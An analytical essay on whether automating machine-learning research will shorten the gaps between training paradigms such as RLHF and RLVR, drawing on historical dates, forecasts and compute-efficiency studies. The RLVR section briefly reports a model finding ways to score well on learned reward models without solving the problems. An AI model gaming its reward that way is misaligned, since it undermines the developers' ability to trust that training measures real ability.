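# Does automating machine-learning research bring new training paradigms sooner?

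## What is the claim that automation brings new training paradigms sooner?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments and checking results. Laboratories like OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models, already give much of this work to their own models. Some researchers and commentators expect this to bring the next big change in training sooner, because people will have more time and better means to look for new training methods once machines do the routine work. Such changes have been rare, and laboratories have spent years refining each one, so shorter gaps between them could change the pace of the whole field.

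### How laboratories train a language model

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, its weights, which at first encode nothing useful. In pretraining, a laboratory trains the model on a huge body of text to predict the next piece, usually a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to give the correct piece a higher probability. Over trillions of pieces, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of mathematics and programming. It is then good at continuing text but awkward to use, because it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Engineers therefore usually train it next on written examples of requests and good replies, which is called instruction tuning.

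Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from two quite different sources.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. People compare answers to the same question and mark the better one, engineers train a second model to predict those choices, and this reward model then scores the main model's new answers. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. A decent answer defines it as the value of the next best alternative given up and illustrates it with, say, the wages a student forgoes by studying for an hour. Scoring that answer means weighing its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness without an answer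 key. The reward model might give it 0.8 and a rambling version 0.3 (invented numbers), and training would push the main model towards the clearer style. Lambert's lecture slides use the example of judging which backflip is better, which most people can do at a glance but few could write as a program.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. If the question is the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the program extracts the final number from the response and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it isn't. For code, the program runs tests. A function for the Fibonacci numbers, for example, gets a reward only if it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. During training, the model samples many answers to many questions, and its weights are adjusted to make the correct answers more likely. This is repeated with the same questions,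 in some cases hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert reports that the improvement carries over to questions, and to some subjects, that were not in the training data. OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, were the first models trained successfully with this method, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

The newer training methods build on the older ones. Reasoning models such as R1 still undergo a lot of RLHF, and all of them start from pretraining. Epoch AI warns in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that real training is far more complicated than the usual split into pretraining and everything after it.

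### What counts as a training paradigm

A training paradigm is a broad way of training AI models that many laboratories adopt and then refine for years. Pretraining, RLHF and RLVR are examples. A cleaner dataset or a better-tuned setting is a refinement within a paradigm.

The word "paradigm" comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) defined paradigms as recognised achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions" to a community of researchers. While a paradigm lasts, researchers do what Kuhn called normal science, which resembles solving puzzles because the methods are familiar and a competent person has a reasonable chance of success. A revolution replaces the paradigm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that revolutions revise existing beliefs and practices, and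 that a science can even lose explanations it once had, so a revolution is more than a period of faster progress.

AI researchers use the word "paradigm" more loosely. Years of work on RLHF do look like normal science, but RLVR overturned very little. Lambert describes the change mostly as a reallocation of the stages of training, and points out that rewarding a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Research groups had trained language models on checkable answers before o1, but their methods either did not scale as far or reduced the models' general ability.

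"Sooner" could mean that a laboratory has a new idea earlier, or that it takes less time to turn an old idea into a method that works in a leading model, which requires a great deal of engineering. The next paradigm is easier to reach through automation if a neglected paper already describes it than if nobody has thought of it yet.

Kuhn's account also fits poorly with the idea that spare time produces revolutions. He says scientists keep their paradigm until troublesome failures pile up, and only then search in earnest for a replacement. Faster puzzle-solving might expose those failures earlier, which would be another route to an early revolution that doesn't depend on spare time.

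### Routine engineering and the choice of directions

The argument that automation brings new paradigms sooner relies on a division of labour between routine engineering and choosing directions. Routine engineering means carrying out a research idea that someone has already chosen, by writing and debugging code, launching and monitoring training runs, tuning settings and processing data. Choosing directions means deciding which ideas deserve that effort. This takes research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known.

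Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes a similar distinction. It classes code, infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering, and choosing experiments, interpreting results and finding the next idea as research. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, which is research work. It still lags well behind them at choosing goals in both research and engineering, so its strengths don't follow this division.

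Laboratories say that research and engineering overlap. Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, tells applicants that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. Dean Ball's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published on Hyperdimensional, says that laboratory executives have for years called the distinction false, and that OpenAI gives its people the single title "Member of the Technical Staff". The overlap makes it hard to measure the time that automation saves. Someone who debugs a failing run is doing routine engineering, but may also learn from it that the idea behind the run is a bad one.

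Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks that go into AI research and development and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The tasks fall into six groups, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Routine engineering is mostly in building and running. Choosing directions belongs to deciding and to the part of design that produces research ideas, while analysis involves both engineering and choosing directions. When OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents into these groups, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is consistent with people keeping the decisions and delegating the rest, though volume of text is a crude measure of who decides, since a very short plan can direct a month of experiments.

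### The argument in five links

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems take over routine engineering.
2. Researchers gain time.
3. They spend that time on new directions.
4. Because they test more directions, a new training paradigm arrives sooner.
5. The new paradigm yields AI systems that can do still more of the research.

The list contains three separate claims: that engineering gets faster, that new paradigms arrive sooner, and, most boldly, that each new paradigm then helps produce the next. Evidence of faster coding by itself supports at most the first claim, and a person can accept that claim while rejecting the other two.

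Usage logs, surveys and records of how staff spend their weeks could in principle show whether AI takes over the engineering, whether researchers gain time from it, and what they do with that time. AI can take over much of the engineering without giving researchers more time. OpenAI says that its researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, but it cautions that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of their effort. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. An engineer who saves three hours of typing but spends three more on review has no extra time for new ideas. Researchers who do gain time may not spend it on new directions. In the imaginary laboratory of 1,000 staff that Hyperdimensional uses as an illustration, 800 people work on gains within the current paradigm,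 and the free hours could go to that work instead.

The step from more directions to an earlier paradigm can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the last ten years of AI with twice as many ideas under test. The claim therefore depends on a model of how discovery works. The simplest model treats research as a lottery. If a field tests *n* directions a year and each has a chance *p* of becoming a new paradigm, the average wait is 1/(*np*) years. With 20 directions a year and a one-in-60 chance for each, the average wait is three years, and doubling the number of directions to 40 cuts it to eighteen months.

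These numbers are made up, and the halving depends on questionable assumptions. Researchers probably test their most promising ideas first. If the 20 extra directions have only half the chance of the original 20, the average wait falls to two years instead of eighteen months. Some methods also have prerequisites. Lambert cites several sources suggesting that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, because weaker models lacked the underlying ability. If the next paradigm needs a model that is two years away, no amount of testing will produce it sooner. The lottery model also leaves out the computing power that each test uses.

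The last link in the argument rests partly on history and partly on a model. RLVR greatly improved models at coding and mathematics, so at least one new paradigm has produced better research assistants. But one example is not enough to establish whether such gains shorten each successive wait for a new paradigm by enough to keep the process speeding up.

### Weston and Foerster's version

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, state the claim directly in their position paper *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They list several past paradigm shifts, each of which combined new data with a new method: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with the neural network AlexNet; web text with the transformer, the design behind today's language models; examples of instruction-following with RLHF; and collections of checkable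 reasoning problems with RLVR. They say each shift took human researchers significant effort, with many intermediate results and dead ends. "Any improvement in our ability to do research will speed up this process," they write, and they conclude that AI systems built to collaborate with researchers should help find the paradigm shifts that are still missing.

Weston and Foerster offer no model or measurement to support this. Their history shows that the search was laborious, but not that the amount of labour determined when new paradigms were found, since the researchers may also have been waiting for better base models or more computing power. The word "any" is also too strong, because an improvement speeds up the search only if it affects a step that was holding the search back.

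The claim is also part of their larger argument that the field should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people and aim instead for what they call co-improvement, in which people and AI do the research together. They say this would be both faster and safer. They want laboratories to train AI systems in the skills of a research partner, including identifying problems, brainstorming methods, designing experiments and analysing errors, and they remark that there is much more to "solving" AI than coding.

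### Who supplies the ideas

In the five-link argument, people supply the ideas and AI does the work of testing them. An Anthropic employee quoted by the company describes current practice in much the same way, saying that humans have ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. In Hyperdimensional, Ball grants that models often fail altogether at producing interesting hypotheses, but he questions whether they need to produce them. He argues that a brilliant researcher with many automated junior researchers could test ideas that were previously out of reach, and he thinks it would be strange if this brought no meaningful gains in the search for new paradigms. He leaves the size of the gains open, because it depends on how good the researchers' ideas are, how many novel directions remain, and how many of those need fresh data from the physical world.

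An army of juniors helps in a slightly different way from a free afternoon. It makes each test cheaper, whereas the free afternoon gives a person more time to think. The difference shows up in a remark by Anthropic that its staff, working with highly capable models, now generate far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue. Where ideas already outrun the capacity to test them, extra thinking time adds little, and cheaper tests or better selection add more. (Many of those ideas presumably have nothing to do with training methods, so the remark is only suggestive.)

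In a more radical version of the claim, AI supplies the ideas too. Anthropic describes the two versions as separate futures. In one, people go on setting research directions and judging results, and in the other, AI systems design their own successors while people move to oversight. If AI can find new paradigms by itself, the claim no longer depends on whether researchers gain time or how they spend it. Evidence that researchers put their saved hours into small refinements would therefore weaken only the version in which people supply the ideas, while evidence that AI systems have poor research taste would weaken only the more radical one. Weston and Foerster take a position in between, in which people and AI brainstorm together.

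Anthropic also argues that AI progress could accelerate without a new paradigm. It says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In Anthropic's view, Claude is good at this cycle, so AI development would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste. On this reasoning, a laboratory could move several times faster than before without the next paradigm arriving any sooner.

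## How long did earlier training paradigms take to arrive?

Researchers published the core of RLHF almost five years before OpenAI used it in a leading language model. For RLVR, the gap was about two and a half years, which might suggest that paradigms were already arriving faster before AI did much of the engineering. But there are only a handful of cases, and the apparent trend changes with the dates one counts from.

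### Five steps and their dates

Each of the five steps below has a date of first publication and an adoption date, when a frontier laboratory first released a leading model built on it. Two of the steps, the deep network AlexNet and the transformer, are network designs rather than ways of training, but they appear in the usual lists of the field's big shifts, including Weston and Foerster's.

AlexNet won an image-recognition competition in 2012. Google researchers proposed the transformer in June 2017, and the first well-known language models built on it, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, followed in 2018. Both were pretrained on raw text and then fine-tuned, a practice that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) traces to a 2015 paper by Dai and Le.

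The start date used here for RLHF is June 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described training game-playing programs and simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. Its adoption date is March 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The start date used here for RLVR is also March 2022, when *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early method for training a language model on its own correct answers. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

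| Step | First publication | Adoption date | Publication to adoption | Since previous publication | Since previous adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks on ImageNet | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2012 (AlexNet) | under 1 year | – | – |
| Pretraining | 2015 (Dai and Le) | 2018 (GPT, BERT) | 3 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 2018 (GPT, BERT) | 1 year | 2 years | 0 |
| RLHF | June 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | March 2022 (InstructGPT) | 4 years 9 months | 0 | 4 years |
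| RLVR | March 2022 (Zelikman and colleagues) | September 2024 (o1-preview) | 2 years 6 months | 4 years 9 months | 2 years 6 months |

The gaps between paradigms shrink from six years to four to two and a half if we use adoption dates and count pretraining and the transformer as one arrival. Measured by first publication, the gaps are three years, two years, zero and nearly five years. The gap of zero arises because the transformer and the preference-learning paper appeared in the same month.

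The adoption dates are open to dispute too. GPT was small by later standards, so one could reasonably date *large-scale* pretraining to GPT-3 in 2020. Most people first encountered RLHF through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

| Dates chosen | Gaps between arrivals, in years |
|---|---|
| Adoption, as in the table above | 6, 4, 2.5 |
| Adoption, with RLHF dated to ChatGPT | 6, 4.5, 2 |
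| Adoption, with the transformer in 2018 and pretraining dated to GPT-3 | 6, 2, 2, 2.5 |
| First publication | 3, 2, 0, 5 |

With GPT-3 as the marker for pretraining, the gaps have not shortened at all since 2018.

First publications are even harder to date. Christiano and colleagues cite experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009, and counting from then, RLHF would have taken about thirteen years to arrive. The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3*, by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, which presented it as a novel method in November 2024. That was two months after o1-preview, so dating the paradigm by its name would put its adoption before its publication.

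Even if the gaps did shrink, automated research can't be the reason, because for most of this period AI systems could do very little of the work of building AI. More researchers, more money and larger computers are more likely causes, and they could keep shortening the gaps, or stop doing so, whatever happens to automation.

### RLHF, from simulated robots to ChatGPT

The 2017 work took an existing idea to a much larger scale. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. Those earlier systems handled small problems, such as tasks with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. By 2017 researchers could train deep neural networks by reinforcement learning, but each network needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone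 could pay people to judge. With a reward model, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Nobody could apply the method to a capable general-purpose language model in June 2017, because none existed. The first trial came in September 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues used it on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a successor of GPT. The two easy tasks were to continue a story in a more cheerful or more descriptive style. They needed only 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred the new continuations to the original model's 86 to 88% of the time.

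Summarizing was much harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of its summaries of news articles. The hired labellers still preferred these to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to spot and a fairly safe sign that a summary is accurate. The researchers' own choices among four Reddit summaries matched the labellers' only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

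Engineering problems also slowed the work. The system collected labels, retrained the reward model and trained the language model all at once, so a bug in any one of these broke the whole run. The team often had to switch to a simpler setup to find and fix a bug, then switch back. They sometimes discovered bad labels only after training had finished. For later work, they planned to collect labels in batches, which would let them test each part separately.

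By 2022, suitable prompts were scarce. GPT-3 did not reliably follow instructions, so its customers rarely sent it any. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had their contractors write the first prompts. They trained an early version on these, then collected more from customers who tried it. They ended up with about 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and about 40 contractors to label the answers.

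The method itself took relatively little computing power. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The method still depended on someone having already paid to train GPT-3.

Researchers also kept working on the idea. Paul Christiano is an author of the 2017, 2019 and 2022 papers, and OpenAI published further work on summaries in between. The first trial on a pretrained language model came a little over two years after the 2017 paper, and InstructGPT came about two and a half years after that. The first gap was largely a wait for the right kind of model. During the second, the team worked on labels, prompts, software and larger models, but the papers don't show how long each took. AI coding tools would have helped with the software, but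 much less with finding out what the labellers were rewarding.

### RLVR, from self-taught reasoning to o1

Researchers had also used programs to reward language models before 2022. Ziegler and colleagues cite work from 2015 that used reinforcement learning to improve translations, scoring each one by how closely it matched a reference translation. Ziegler and colleagues chose human judgement instead because such scores were poor proxies for what people wanted. The correct answer to a mathematics problem is a much better target, provided that the model sometimes reaches it.

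Zelikman and colleagues gave a model questions with known answers and asked it to write out its reasoning. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. Where the model had failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. The model started with under 1% accuracy at adding two-digit numbers, and after 16 rounds it could add numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy. On a test of common sense, it nearly matched a model thirty times its size.

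The model was GPT-J, with six billion parameters. The weaker GPT-2 could not get started, even on arithmetic. The paper left a thorough search for better settings to future work, citing limited computing power.

The need for a capable starting model follows from the way the training works. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method that samples 16 answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the average of its group:

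*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. A model with probability *p* of solving a question gets at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>. At *p* = 0.1%, this probability is 1.6%, so nearly every question is wasted. At 15.6%, the average score of DeepSeek's model on a hard mathematics competition before this training, it is 93%. A moderate improvement in the base model can therefore make this training work where it would otherwise have failed.

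Several groups worked on the problem between 2022 and 2024. Among the projects Lambert lists, TRICE trained models on reasoning traces, VinePPO gave a simple right-or-wrong reward on school and competition mathematics, and others ran code or checked formal proofs. The delay therefore wasn't due to a lack of interest, though outsiders can't tell how early the frontier laboratories tried such training at full scale.

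DeepSeek's own run was large, with 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) long, a limit later raised to 65,536. Such long answers require a model that can handle long texts, which Lambert counts as another prerequisite. The team also had to find out which methods to leave out. It dropped learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the model found ways to score well without solving the problem. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the steps behind well-known results, notes two further attempts that failed early on.

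A weak base model explains only part of the wait. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters and got 47.0% on the competition. The same model reached 72.6% when it learned from the large model's answers instead, which the team took as a sign that small models gain less from their own reinforcement learning. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists groups that soon got 50.0% and then 60.4% from the same 32-billion-parameter base with better versions of the reinforcement learning. Some of the small model's apparent weakness therefore came from how it was trained. The base model was recent, though, so these results don't show that a model from 2022 could have done as well.

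A strong model and a checkable reward were not enough either. When Lambert and colleagues added a final stage of RLVR to a 405-billion-parameter model, its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 59.9 to 67.3, a useful gain but far smaller than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek and another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, published reasoning models in the same week of January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and Lambert lists 26 notable reports on such models for that year. The prerequisites may have only just fallen into place, so that several groups were bound to succeed at about the same time. In that case, testing more directions would hardly have brought RLVR forward. Or the method may have been workable for a while, and other groups learned from o1 which of many directions to take. Testing more directions would then have produced RLVR sooner. The public record isn't enough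 to tell which explanation is right, because every group that succeeded in 2025 already knew that OpenAI had.

### Does each paradigm need a new source of data?

In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), the AI researcher Jack Morris instead attributes each big breakthrough to a source of data that researchers had become able to use at scale. These sources were labelled pictures for AlexNet, the web for the transformer, human judgements for RLHF, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers for reasoning models. He argues that the underlying ideas were decades old. The standard way of training a model to predict text goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning behind RLHF and reasoning models goes back to methods from 1992.

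As evidence, Morris cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer in hundreds of ways and only matched the transformer's performance on the same data. He concludes that there is an upper limit to what any method can learn from a given dataset. He thinks that if AlexNet or the transformer had never existed, some other design would probably have served the same purpose.

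The dates support only part of this. Morris credits RLHF, as far as he knows, to the 2022 InstructGPT paper, but work on it had begun five years earlier. More importantly, most of the data existed before the breakthroughs. ImageNet dates from 2009, three years before AlexNet. The web was full of text long before 2018, and compilers are older than the web. Zelikman and colleagues had thousands of school mathematics problems with answers in 2022. In these cases the field lacked a method or model that could use the data. RLHF fits Morris's account best, because researchers had to create its data and ran short of instructions. Even there, a model trained on 60,000 comparisons in 2019 mostly copied.

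His example of two designs with equal scores is also weaker than it looks. The scores may have been equal because both designs shared some other limit, such as size or amount of training. And both were trained on the same text to do the same thing, so we can learn little from the comparison about changing what a model is rewarded for.

Weston and Foerster's pairing of new data with a new method fits the dates better, and Morris's own forecast also supports it. He names video as a likely next source of data. People already upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, but he expects Google to train on it only once models are efficient enough or computers large enough.

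Morris also predicts that the next breakthrough will revive something already known, and the table supports this prediction. If the next paradigm takes as long as RLHF or RLVR did to get from publication to adoption, and a laboratory adopts it in 2027, its founding paper came out between 2022 and 2025. Automation would then help mainly by turning old ideas into working methods and by making it easier to retry ideas that failed on weaker models.

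### Has a new paradigm arrived since RLVR?

By October 2026, no successor to RLVR had clearly become established as a training paradigm. The most often discussed candidate is continual learning, in which a model would keep updating its weights from experience while in use. Today's models stop learning when training ends, apart from what they can hold in a single conversation or in notes. Another proposal would let models reason in internal numbers instead of words, an approach some writers call "neuralese".

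In December 2025, Weston and Foerster surveyed several other lines of work that might lead to the next paradigm. In self-play, a model sets its own tasks and learns from them, but the quality and variety of the tasks remain open problems. Models can also score their own work, but researchers still need ways to check that the scores are reliable. Weston and Foerster say that work on AI that changes its own architecture or code is at an early stage.

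The number of paradigms depends partly on how strictly one defines the term. Much recent training rewards models for completing long tasks with tools, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The reward still comes from an automatic check, so this is most naturally seen as a refinement of RLVR. By Morris's test it might qualify as new, since the model learns from its own actions in a simulated workplace. Weston and Foerster point out that synthetic data and language models used as judges are already standard building blocks of leading models. Counting those as paradigms would make the table longer and the gaps shorter.

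Labs also keep their methods secret. OpenAI was training o1 before the public knew such models existed, and some lab may now be secretly developing a successor to o1's training method.

Published estimates of the yearly chance of a breakthrough are scarce and informal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, has suggested "maybe like 8%/yr" for a breakthrough such as neuralese or online learning, a close relative of continual learning. He meant one that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, once researchers had scaled it up and worked on the details. At that rate, the average wait is about twelve years, and the chance of at least one in a decade is 57%. A new paradigm only as important as RLHF would be a smaller advance, so its yearly chance should be higher.

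### How much can so few cases show?

Even if the dates are correct, adoption gaps of six, four and two and a half years are weak evidence of a downward trend. Three unequal gaps can occur in six orders, so chance alone would put them in descending order one time in six.

The average wait is very uncertain too. Counting pretraining and the transformer as one, three paradigms followed AlexNet in the fourteen years to late 2026. If arrivals are random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from about 1.6 to 23 years.

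Suppose new paradigms have been arriving at random, once every 2.5 years on average, which is the time between InstructGPT and o1-preview. Suppose also that automation might double that rate. The chance of exactly *k* arrivals in a period is e<sup>−*m*</sup>*m<sup>k</sup>*/*k*!, where *m* is the expected number of arrivals. Over the next 2.5 years, *m* is 1 at the old rate and 2 at the doubled rate.

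| New paradigms in 2.5 years | Chance at the old rate | Chance at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two or more | 26% | 59% |

Two new paradigms by early 2029 would be only modest evidence that the rate had doubled, because they would be about 2.2 times as likely under a doubled rate as under the old one. Someone who now gives the doubling a 20% chance should then raise it to 36%. Only one new paradigm would count slightly against the doubling, because that outcome is a little more likely at the old rate.

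The same calculation applies to the 25 months since o1-preview. A gap at least that long has a 43% chance at the old rate and a 19% chance at double the rate, which favours the old rate by a factor of about 2.3. But automation was much less advanced at the start of those months than at the end, and a paradigm it helped find could already be published but not yet used in a leading model.

Waiting longer helps little. Over ten years, the expected number of new paradigms is four at the old rate and eight at the doubled rate. Declaring a speed-up after eight or more would give a false alarm about 5% of the time and miss a real doubling 45% of the time. These figures also assume that each arrival is independent of the others. But RLHF and RLVR both had to wait for better pretrained models, so one advance can make several methods possible at once, and a cluster of new paradigms could appear without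 any lasting change in the rate.

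## How much of AI progress comes from new paradigms?

A few large changes seem to account for most of the measured gains in training efficiency, although most of the work certainly goes into small improvements. The usual measures also miss most of what RLHF and RLVR added. So it probably matters whether the next paradigm takes two years to arrive or four, which it hardly would if small improvements drove nearly all of AI progress.

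### Clark's case for small fixes

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued a month before the company did that AI could speed up its own development without any radical ideas. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, he says the field advances mostly by scaling up and fixing what breaks, the same cycle Anthropic later described. Occasionally, someone has an idea that makes far better use of the same resources. His examples are the transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text.

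AI systems are already good at parts of this cycle. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program, and the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. In a test called PostTrainBench, AI agents fine-tune small models to do better on a chosen benchmark. By April 2026, the models tuned by the best agents scored 25 to 28%, while the versions released by the models' developers scored 51%.

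Both tests set a predefined goal and score the result automatically. They show that AI can do much of the fixing, but they don't measure how much of the field's progress comes from fixing. Clark bases his view of that share on his own reading of the field's history and on Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

In the comments on Import AI, a reader whom Clark calls "herbie" replied that models might soon do the work of junior researchers but would still lack taste and creativity. The reader argued that the space of possible ideas is huge and creativity is "an insanely powerful shortcut" through it, so without creative models we should expect only a modest speed-up. Clark agreed that this was the weak spot and said he had the least evidence of AI contributing big, paradigm-shifting insights. He added that even if only engineering improved, companies would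 still move faster and need less labour.

That may be true of companies, but it leaves open how fast the technology would improve. Clark writes that uncreative AI systems could push themselves forward "albeit at a slower rate". How much slower depends on how much past progress came from rare ideas, and he gives no figure.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

One way to estimate how much new paradigms contribute is to measure how much computing power each improvement saves. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which for language models is often a fixed prediction loss. This loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next piece of text. If the model gives the correct piece a 10% chance, the loss on that piece is 2.3, and at 20% it is 1.6.

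*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 per year.

Researchers compare two methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance. If the old method needs ten units of compute and the new one needs two, the gain is 5×.

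Estimates for the whole field rely on models that laboratories happened to release, because nobody can retrain every past model under controlled conditions. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho describes two approaches. One is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. The other is to fit a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and time. Both approaches have little data because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy.

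*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls three- to fourfold a year. Other estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses benchmark scores instead of loss and estimates about 60× a year. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

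Some of the apparent savings in compute come from training small models on large models' answers, because the usual accounting counts only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, but only because someone had already trained BERT.

### Which changes produced the gains

Ho and others estimated that pretraining efficiency rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tried to find out which inventions were responsible, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

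They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time. In a small transformer, they replaced modern components, such as the method for tracking word order or the procedure for adjusting the weights, with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's own, gave 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×. Multiplying the gains from many small improvements can therefore overstate their combined effect.

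That left most of the 22,000× unexplained, so the team tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained models of between 1.6 and 29 million parameters in three families: a modern transformer, a transformer with older components, and an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before 2017. In each family, the loss *L* fell with compute *C* along a curve of this form:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>

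The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The constant *A* sets the height of the curve, and *α* sets how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. The estimated *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, the LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or *C*<sup>1.39</sup>. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, or by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9× at an easy loss target to 29× at a harder one.

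Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose value depends on scale, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Under a 2020 rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, it would increase both about 3.2 times. The two rules perform about equally well at the model sizes used to derive the 2020 rule, but following that rule wastes more and more compute as models grow.

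Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the gains are as follows. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better split between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller changes included in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the total. The total is very uncertain, because the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's *α* by 25% up or down makes the total range from 485× to 35,860×, even when the curve has to pass through a measured result. The two changes still account for most of the gain. A more serious worry is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling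 LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

These results support the view that a few changes matter enormously, but neither the transformer nor the Chinchilla rule is a new training paradigm. Transformers learned by predicting text, as LSTMs did. The Chinchilla rule corrected a mistake that came partly from studying models that were too small, which is the kind of fix Clark describes.

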